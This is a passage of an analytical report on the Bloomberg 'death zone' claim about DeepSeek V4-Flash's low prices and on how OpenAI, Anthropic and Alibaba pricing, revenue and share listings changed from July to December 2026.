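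Bloomberg referred to "what's been described as a death zone", without saying who had described it that way, and placed the zone on a widely shared Artificial Analysis chart that plots each model's Intelligence Index score against its cost per task. Willison (2026) described the chart on 31 July in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Artificial Analysis had shaded only a "most attractive quadrant" at the upper left, for capable and cheap models, and V4-Flash stood alone at its far left edge.

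Users marked the unattractive part of the chart themselves. *毒圈缩圈* (黄, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reproduced a version credited to the X user Panda@Cerul.ai, which marked off everything below and to the right of V4-Flash. Chinese users called this area the "kill line" (斩杀线) and English speakers called it the "kill zone", both terms from video games. A Reddit post about the "kill line" received 812 points, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash Just Drew a Pretty Brutal "Kill Line"* (Tabbit, 2026). "Death zone" was probably a variant of these names.

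### Two claims in one report

Bloomberg's definition was fairly exact. A developer that charges more than DeepSeek for the same capability, or offers less capability at the same price, "might as well not try". V4-Flash scored 50 and cost about $0.03 per task, so a model is in the zone if:

score ≤ 50 and cost per task ≥ $0.03, with at least one of the two worse than V4-Flash's

V4-Flash then dominates the other model, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Bloomberg said mid-market developers now had to cut prices to DeepSeek's level or spend heavily on better models. It placed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max above the zone.

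The report's opening sentence was broader and covered anyone with neither frontier technology nor extremely low prices. GLM-5.2, which scored 51, falls outside the narrower version of the zone by one point, even though it cost 19 times as much per task as V4-Flash. The broader version includes it because it was neither a frontier model nor a very cheap one.

Bloomberg made a different claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that cheap, open Chinese models threatened the two companies' ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. Both companies were planning to list their shares and hoped for valuations of at least US$1 trillion, which depended on high profit margins. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models scored far above 50, so they were outside the zone. The headline's phrase "rival US model makers" made it easy to read the two claims as one.

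### Why DeepSeek V4-Flash was so cheap

DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash on 31 July. It was the same size and price as the April version but scored 10 points higher, and six points higher than DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek attributed the improvement largely to a new round of fine-tuning (further training after the main training run).

The model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion, so the DeepSeek model needs roughly a seventh of the computation per token. DeepSeek also reduced the computation and memory needed for long inputs by compressing what the model stores about earlier tokens, as DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explained. Some layers condense every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries. The others condense every 128 tokens into one entry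 and use all of them. At the maximum input of a million tokens, the model needs 10% of the computation that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needed and 7% of the memory for stored entries.

Cached input was the other big saving. DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million cached tokens, a 98% discount, while most of the industry offered 90%. The 64-step agent job that cost $1.58 at Qwen3.8-Max's prices would have cost 4.0 cents at V4-Flash's, or 9.0 cents if the cache discount had been 90%.

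Bloomberg called the $0.03 figure the cost of "a complex real-world workload", but it is an average that also includes short exam-style questions. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gave three cents as the cost of the full benchmark suite. That cannot be right, because V4-Flash generated about 206 million output tokens on the suite, which would cost $58 at $0.28 per million.

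Claude Fable 5 cost $3.15 per task, about 105 times as much. But it scored 10 points higher, so the two products are not equivalent.

### Which models were dominated

The table compares 11 models on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The figures come from The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, The Next Web, 黄 and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is approximate.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task | Dominated by |
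|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $3.15 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | About 59 | $1.86 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.86 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 56 | $1.14 | Kimi K3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.78 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 | $0.05 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.57 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 50 | $0.03 | – |
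| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 50 | $0.50 | V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 46 | $0.53 | V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 | V4-Flash |

Only three of these models were in the death zone, and two of them were Chinese. Willison, describing the chart, adds GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M3, all Chinese, which cost about ten times as much as V4-Flash but were no more capable. The zone was therefore at least as much a problem for Chinese developers as for American ones.

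Bloomberg was right to place Qwen3.8-Max above DeepSeek's zone, but Kimi K3 scored one point higher and cost 25% less. A buyer who considered only score and price would have had no reason to choose Qwen3.8-Max over Kimi K3, even if their scores had tied.

OpenAI's Luna was the other model that was hard to compete with. After an 80% price cut on 30 July, it matched GLM-5.2's score at less than a tenth of the cost. The cost gap between Luna and V4-Flash is less certain. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gave Luna's cost as $0.05, while Artificial Analysis said V4-Flash was about 60% cheaper, which implies $0.07 or $0.08 for Luna. At any of these costs, no other model beat Luna on both score and cost.

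### What a single score leaves out

The conclusion that models in the "death zone" will fail commercially assumes that customers choose by one score and one cost. 黄 argued that they more or less do, and that business moves quickly to the model with the best ratio of performance to price, leaving "no second prize". A Reddit user quoted by Tabbit objected that if dominated models really failed, earlier rivals would already have driven most of the models on the chart out of the market. Those models survive because every use has requirements beyond that score and cost.

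Accuracy is one such requirement. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, V4-Flash answered 37% of questions correctly. When it did not give the right answer, it guessed 84% of the time rather than declining, which comes to about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 each gave about 28, judging by Artificial Analysis' July results (2026). A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions might pay much more to halve the number of wrong answers.

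V4-Flash also handles only text, so its price is irrelevant to customers who need to process photographs or video. Models with similar overall scores can also differ on particular kinds of work. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739 and V4-Flash scored 1,559. At that gap, judges should prefer Qwen3.8-Max's work about 74% of the time. Qwen3.8-Max also beat Kimi K3 on this test.

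The chart's cost scale can also mislead because it is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, not equal amounts of money. A company with 1,000 tasks a day would save about $20 to $50 a day by moving from Luna to V4-Flash, and more than $3,000 a day by moving from Fable 5 to V4-Flash. Being dominated by a couple of cents per task matters only to customers with enormous volumes.

Customers also combine models. Dermot McGrath, founder of the Shanghai consultancy ZenGen Labs, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's Claude Code planned research on hundreds of companies and DeepSeek carried it out.

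### From benchmark costs to real bills

Cost per task predicts a customer's bill only if the customer's work resembles the benchmark. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. According to 黄, V4-Pro cost 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini on one benchmark and 41% more on another.

The software around the model matters too. 黄 also described an independent test in which V4-Flash used four coding agents to fix the same set of real bugs. The results were similar in quality, but token use and time varied by a factor of four. That is far smaller than the hundredfold gap between V4-Flash and Fable 5, but larger than the gap between V4-Flash and Luna.

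Artificial Analysis' own cost figures changed a lot over a few weeks. In mid-July, the firm put GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 per task and GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Both figures were nearly 80% higher by early August, although OpenAI had not changed Sol's token prices. A different calculation or reasoning setting could explain the change. Kimi K3 cost $0.86 per task in August and $2.00 in the firm's later comparison, which used a newer version of the index. These changes make close comparisons unreliable, but they are too small to explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash cost about 17 times as much as V4-Flash.

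Failed work can matter more than any of these differences. 黄 gave the example of a 20-step task that fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks, while one that is right 90% of the time completes only 12%. If a customer keeps trying until the task succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is:

(model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

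Suppose the better model costs $3.15 per attempt, like Fable 5, and the weaker one $0.03, like V4-Flash. With no checking, a finished task costs about $8.80 with the better model and $0.25 with the weaker one. If an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the better model becomes cheaper, at about $23 per finished task compared with $41 for the weaker one.

These success rates are invented, and real agents can often correct their own mistakes. The example still shows that the death zone argument applies best to work a computer can check automatically, such as code with good tests, and less well to work people must review.

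### Switching models, tools and trust

Switching between models is often technically easy. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) observed that many applications no longer depend on one provider. Vinesh Sukumar, a vice president at the chip designer Qualcomm, expected a market for "intelligent routers", programs that send each task to the most suitable model. DeepSeek has also made its models compatible with American software, and advertised one-click setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it launched the final version of V4-Pro in August (DeepSeek, 2026).

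The Next Web's *The ‘death zone’* (2026) reported that American developers, none of whom it named, replied that the most valuable work was moving from models to agents, tools and deployment, where open weights are less of an advantage and customers still pay for trust. The argument looks weak for tools, because a customer can keep an American tool and stop paying for the American model behind it. McGrath ran DeepSeek's model inside Claude Code, and Codex users can choose DeepSeek too.

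Trust is a better defence. American officials have warned of security risks and censorship in Chinese models, and some companies in regulated industries cannot send data to a Chinese provider. A company can avoid part of this problem by running the open-weight V4-Flash on its own machines, and a compressed version needs only 110 gigabytes of memory. But the model would keep any bias it learned in training, and the company would have to pay for hardware and staff.

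Until recently, customers also doubted the reliability of Chinese models. McGrath said that a few months earlier the models had been too unreliable at using other software and at long tasks. Easy switching also makes DeepSeek's position less secure, since customers who came for the price can leave when it rises.

### DeepSeek's price rise

In Bloomberg's report, Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said China's AI providers were in "a brutal price war, prioritizing market share over profitability". Nine days later, DeepSeek announced much higher prices. If V4-Flash's price was too low to last, the boundary of the death zone was also too low to last.

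The increase took effect on 16 August. The peak-hour output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). V4-Pro's price for cached input rose twelvefold, which is the 1,100% increase in the headline of Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). In September DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and lowered its prices again. The table's August and September figures come from deepakness' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. The last row applies each set of prices to the same 64-step job as before.

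| US dollars per million tokens | V4-Flash, July | V4-Flash, August, peak | V4-Flash, August, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, peak | V4.1-Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Cached input | 0.0028 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Output | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Bill for the example job | 4.0 cents | 16.4 cents | 8.2 cents | 10.6 cents | 5.3 cents |

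Peak-hour prices in August were 3.1 to 5 times July's prices, depending on the type of token. V4-Flash's cost per task must therefore have risen to between 9 and 15 cents during peak hours. Luna, an American model, cost 5 to 8 cents and scored a point higher, so for part of each day it beat the model that had defined the death zone on both price and score.

Off-peak, V4-Flash cost about 4 to 8 cents, roughly the same as Luna. Most American customers would have paid the off-peak rate during their working day, because DeepSeek's peak periods, three hours from 9 a.m. and four hours from 2 p.m. Beijing time, fall at night in New York. European customers would have paid the peak rate in the morning, when it is afternoon in Beijing.

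The increase does not prove that DeepSeek had been selling at a loss. The company said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and it did face a shortage. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) reports that V4-Flash had become the fastest-growing model ever by token use. Other Chinese companies faced the same pressure. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that Z.ai had already raised its prices three times in 2026 and Tencent's cloud business twice.

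DeepSeek could also afford losses for a while because it had recently raised more than US$7 billion from outside investors. But it was preparing to list its own shares, and shareholders would eventually expect a profit.

DeepSeek released V4-Flash under the MIT licence, so other companies can host it, and their competition limits how far DeepSeek can raise prices. After the increase, a host called InferX offered the model at about $0.056 for input and $0.112 for output, according to a Reddit post listed by Tabbit. Those prices are well below even DeepSeek's July prices. But if InferX gave no discount for cached input, the example job would cost 26 cents there, more than at DeepSeek's peak prices.

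By September, DeepSeek's off-peak input prices were almost back to July's level, although output still cost more than twice as much as in July. The low prices were therefore partly temporary, but V4.1-Flash remained very cheap. TechNode (2026) reported that it also beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, so the cheaper model had displaced DeepSeek's own flagship.

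### The pricing power of OpenAI and Anthropic

Kai-Fu Lee, whose startup 01.ai supplies open models to businesses, put the report's second claim most bluntly, telling Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic "would be laughing all the way to the bank" if they had no open Chinese rivals. Lee has a commercial interest in this view, but it is easy to see how cheaper models would reduce those companies' revenue. A company that moves nine of every ten tasks from Fable 5 to V4-Flash would cut its average bill for ten tasks from $31.50 to $3.42, and Anthropic would lose 90% of its revenue from that customer.

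On the hardest tasks, Kimi K3 was the closer competitor, coming within three points of Fable 5 at 27% of the cost. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1% or 2% was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Fable 5 cost less than four times as much per task as K3, a smaller gap than the one Graylin described.

Some customers were still paying a premium in August. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Anthropic processed about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but received roughly half of the spending. At those shares, its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else on the platform. OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than most companies can, so this is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had pricing power. The figures cover only one point in time, so they don't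 show whether that power was shrinking.

On a podcast quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have so much usage that "we do not need to be a gigantically high-margin business" to pay for training. That could work if cheaper AI leads people to use far more of it. A company that halves its margin per token must sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. Altman's argument addresses whether OpenAI can keep paying for new models, but not whether investors should value a lower-margin company at US$1 trillion.

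### Fortune's extension to corporate strategy

On 21 August, Fortune published a commentary by the investor Mark Minevich that extended the term "death zone" to companies that use AI. He applied it to any model, product or company AI strategy that led on neither quality nor price. He wrote that the typical large company had signed a contract with one leading developer in 2024 and had sent it all its AI work ever since. He recommended using frontier models for difficult or heavily regulated work and efficient open models for routine work, and said companies that did so were cutting the cost of running models by 60% to 90% for most of their workloads.

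The advice matches how McGrath worked, but it stretches the original idea a long way. A developer with a dominated model may lose its customers, while a company that buys such a model overpays but can switch when its contract ends. How much it overpays also depends on current prices. Minevich quoted $0.14 per million input tokens for V4-Flash, but DeepSeek had raised that price five days earlier, to $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak.

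## How OpenAI and Anthropic priced their models from July to December 2026

OpenAI cut the token prices of its cheapest model line by at least 90% between June and September 2026, while the most capable American models kept the same prices for new input and output. Cheap Chinese models probably explain much of the fall in low-end prices, but Qwen3.8-Max launched too late to have started it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and Anthropic began trading in November at a valuation of US$1.5 trillion.

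### Prices from June to November

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the 64-step agent job that cost $1.58 on Qwen3.8-Max would cost at those prices, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens. The Claude prices up to 1 September come from Anthropic, and Luna's July prices come from OpenAI. Most of the others come from a timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

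| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | $7.42 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | $3.87 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 | $0.77 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | $3.71 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after 80% cut | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 | $0.15 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5, launch price kept | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | $1.48 |
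| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 | $2.97 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 | $4.07 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | $7.42 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | $2.07 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | $1.48 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | $0.07 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $1.04 |

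Anthropic's first two moves kept prices where they were. Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8 but performed close to Fable 5, which cost twice as much. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic had planned to replace Sonnet 5's introductory launch price with $3 for input and $15 for output on 1 September, but it cancelled the increase on 10 August.

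Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for new input and output but 75% less for cached input, which lowers the example bill by 45%. Woolf put the saving at 70% to 75%, reasoning that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend. In the example, cached input makes up 96% of the tokens but only 60% of the Fable 5 bill, because each cached token costs so little. Anthropic also charges 25% extra for input it stores for five minutes, which would add about $0.34 to the bill for either model.

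By the end of September, Alibaba no longer had a clear price advantage over OpenAI for long agent jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Qwen3.8-Max for new input and 67% more for output, but 60% less for cached input. At equal token use, the example job would cost about a third less on GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf found that GPT-6.1 Sol performed comparably to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model.

In October, OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed to list its shares, according to a headline that accompanied *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from 第一财经. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

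### Why prices fell

The launch of Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August cannot have prompted Opus 5's price or the first Luna cut, because both came in July. The model's preview on 19 July might have influenced them, but OpenAI was already considering price cuts by 12 June, when Semafor summarised a Wall Street Journal report on its plans. At the time, Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4.

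OpenAI's announcement of the Luna price cut suggests that competition from DeepSeek was a factor. It included a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf observed that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro on that chart at its old price. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), developers often wait months before reducing a model's price, but OpenAI waited three weeks. Axios added that cheaper Chinese models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Liu (2026) put more of the responsibility on Chinese competition in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

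Later prices suggest that this competition mattered most for cheap models. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). About a month later, OpenAI charged $0.10 for input and the same $0.50 for output for GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly matched each other's prices for more capable models. GPT-6 Astra had the same three prices as Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol had the same three as Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, with cached input at 5% of the price of new input. A week later, OpenAI adopted that ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two companies were probably watching each other closely, since this many matches are unlikely to be chance, even with round numbers.

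Routing tools help explain why prices changed most for the cheapest models. Semafor reported that some customers saved up to 95% by using costly models only for complex tasks. With a fiftyfold price gap between models, saving 95% requires moving about 97% of tokens to the cheaper one. A developer can therefore lose almost all of a customer's routine work to a slightly cheaper rival. OpenAI tried to keep both kinds of work by suggesting that customers use Sol to plan software and Luna to write it.

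OpenAI's running costs were also falling. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the code that runs on its chips, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains don't overlap, together they lower costs by about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. With no other savings, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of at least 71% on Luna before the cut to avoid losing money on each token afterwards.

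In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about thirteenfold a year, or about 19% a month. OpenAI described a similar fall, saying that Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. The next table compares Epoch AI's trend with the example bills.

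| Change of model | Period | Fall in example bill | Fall on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 26 June to 22 September | 90% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 June to 29 September | 73% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 24 July to 22 September | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | June to 1 September | 45% | About 45% |

Anthropic's prices fell at about the general rate or slightly faster, while Luna's bill ended at less than a fifth of the amount expected from the trend. The comparison understates all four declines because the newer models were also better. It also doesn't separate the effects of technology and competition, because the price of a given score includes the seller's profit. Most likely, cheap Chinese models determined how far Luna's price fell, while rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic shaped most of the September prices.

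Customers' total spending on Vercel's service had risen, even though the average cost per token in Woolf's October data was 43% of its April level.

### How price changes took Luna out of the "death zone"

Luna left the death zone, where V4-Flash dominates other models, partly because OpenAI cut Luna's price and partly because DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's. Most figures below come from the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* and probably use version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Luna's earlier cost is five times its later cost because all its token prices fell by 80%. V4-Flash's July cost comes from version 4.1.

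| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | 52 | About $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 52 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, July prices | 52 | About $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, August prices | 52 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August version | 53 | $0.25 |

At its old price, Luna would have cost about eight times as much as V4-Flash for the same score. After the cut, it cost less than twice as much, which still left it just inside the zone on these scores. On version 4.1, where Luna scored a point higher, it was just outside. DeepSeek's price increase in August then put Luna clearly outside the zone, because it now matched V4-Flash's score at less than half the cost. Luna also scored within a point of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship, at a fifth of the cost.

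Leaving the zone reduced OpenAI's revenue per token. After the July price cut, it had to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue, and at GPT-6 Luna's prices it had to sell at least ten times as many. Even at those prices, it undercut DeepSeek only at peak times. At equal token use, the example job costs 7.4 cents on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 10.6 cents at peak and 5.3 cents off-peak on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

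### How many customers switched

In June, Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek's V4, which its founder, Flo Crivello, called ten times cheaper. Crivello said Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on wages for over two dozen employees, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The saving from switching would probably have been smaller in September, after Anthropic lowered some prices and DeepSeek raised some of its own.

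Jon Gordner, head of the software startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth it if staff then spent two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. Gordner also thought American developers might raise prices as they approached a stock market listing. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, expected the developers to respond to Chinese competition instead. The price cuts began within about two weeks, so Kharazian's prediction has held up better.

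DeepSeek's share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 9% in January to nearly 20% by July, and in August eight of the ten most-used models were Chinese, according to Liu. But American models still led spending in most of nearly 30 task categories, while Chinese models led in seven. Counting tokens exaggerates the success of cheap models. If Chinese tokens cost a tenth as much as American ones, a Chinese share of 80% by volume is only 29% by value.

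OpenRouter is also an unusual marketplace, which Woolf described as the place people go for open-weight models. A company that wants only Claude or GPT can buy from the developer or its usual cloud provider, and that spending doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

Ramp's billing data, which covers about 70,000 companies (Willison, 2026), is a better guide to ordinary American businesses. Nolan reported that among those that bought AI, the share paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. In July, Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Kharazian concluded that open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. The data would miss a business that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, and a count of paying businesses doesn't measure how much work each one has moved to open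 models.

Some established companies have moved particular products to Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document-review tasks that previously ran on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 after customising American ones. American developers lost business in both cases, but Alibaba and Moonshot do not necessarily gain the revenue.

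On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in American business. After a seven-month inquiry, they found that businesses already used these models widely but that much of the use was hard to track. They attributed the adoption to low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Their company evidence came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These three cases help explain why companies switch, but are too few to show how many do. The chairmen also wanted the United States to build an alternative to Chinese models, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

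The chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with state support. DeepSeek lost RMB 715 million on revenue of RMB 475 million (US$70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, but its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarised. DeepSeek's prices before the August increase therefore covered the direct cost of serving customers, but not its research.

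DeepSeek's revenue also allows a rough estimate of how much business the American companies had lost to it. If every dollar paid to DeepSeek replaced ten dollars of American sales, as at Lindy, they lost about US$0.7 billion over seven months. Anthropic alone took in US$16.3 billion in six months. The estimate leaves out payments to other companies that host DeepSeek's models but includes sales in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

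### Revenue, margins and pricing power

Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table combines figures from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (吕, Nolan, 2026) and the investor-data site Sacra. Some entries are calculated from half-year and nine-month totals. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

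| US$ billion | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure as share of revenue | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 11% to 15% |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the lower estimate for the third-quarter margin, citing Bloomberg. The higher estimate comes from subtracting the first-half profit from the nine-month total, which also excludes settlement costs.

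Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss to two expenses. It had bought US$5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported, and had recorded about US$2 billion in non-cash costs for matching donations. The loss and the slowdown, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reported, could be signs of lost pricing power, but a company that pays extra for capacity usually has too little computing power rather than too few customers.

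Lower prices may still have contributed, because they reduce the revenue from each unit of computing and so raise the share of revenue spent on computing, as more expensive hardware does. Mowshowitz attributed the slower growth to dissatisfaction with several Claude models, a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra, worries about how Fable handles customers' data, and possibly the season. Most of these are quality problems, which could help OpenAI as much as any Chinese developer.

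Sales of Fable 5 are the best evidence that Anthropic had reached a limit on price. Among businesses on Ramp, the model made up only 6% of the tokens bought from Anthropic in July and 11.4% of the spending. Kharazian argued that businesses would not pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. But many of them chose another Claude model, and Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic in Willison's published breakdown. Switching to a cheaper Claude model reduces Anthropic's revenue per token, but it is not evidence that the company is losing customers to Chinese competitors.

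OpenAI's annualised revenue was over US$40 billion in August, up 35% in the quarter to date, according to an article that Willison quoted. The article attributed the growth, which followed a slow start to the year, to the launch of GPT-5.6. Revenue grew despite the Luna price cut, but without separate sales figures for Luna, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cut increased use enough to make up for the lower price.

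Neither company's results through September show a general loss of pricing power. They suggest that OpenAI had little pricing power left in cheap models, where it had to follow DeepSeek, but that frontier developers could still charge $10 and $50 per million tokens. Anthropic's third quarter included only nine days of Opus 5.5's lower price and one month of Fable 5.1's, so fourth-quarter accounts will be a much better test.

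Anthropic is poorly placed to absorb a large fall in prices. It has committed to about US$895 billion of computing and infrastructure spending, with about US$70 billion due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Large customers could also bargain for discounts. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models.

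### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), having raised a record US$81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering price was $83 a share, and the first trade was at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

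Investors evidently did not believe that cheap models had destroyed Anthropic's prospects, but the valuation depends heavily on future margins. Before the accounts came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had calculated that a value of US$965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and annual revenue of at least US$345 billion by 2030. If the margin was below 35%, the firm's estimate of fair value fell by 70% to 81%. PitchBook put the second-quarter margin at about 44%, so a fall of around ten percentage points would cause most of that loss in value.

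OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June but was still raising money privately in early November. According to market reports cited by 吕, it had cut its fundraising target from US$30 billion to US$20 billion and its target valuation from US$1.4 trillion to US$1.25 trillion. 吕 linked lower expectations for OpenAI and Anthropic to falling technology shares, more expensive financing for data centres, and doubts about how soon spending on computing would pay off.

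## Alibaba's shares, cloud results and later models, August to December 2026

By 11 November, Alibaba's shares were close to HK$100, about 15% below their price before the Qwen3.8-Max launch. Its cloud revenue growth rose from 45% in the June quarter to 53% in the September quarter, but the company spent far more on data centres than it earned in cash. On 16 November, it released Qwen4-Max, which cost less to use than Qwen3.8-Max, and kept the weights private.

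### How the shares lost the August gain

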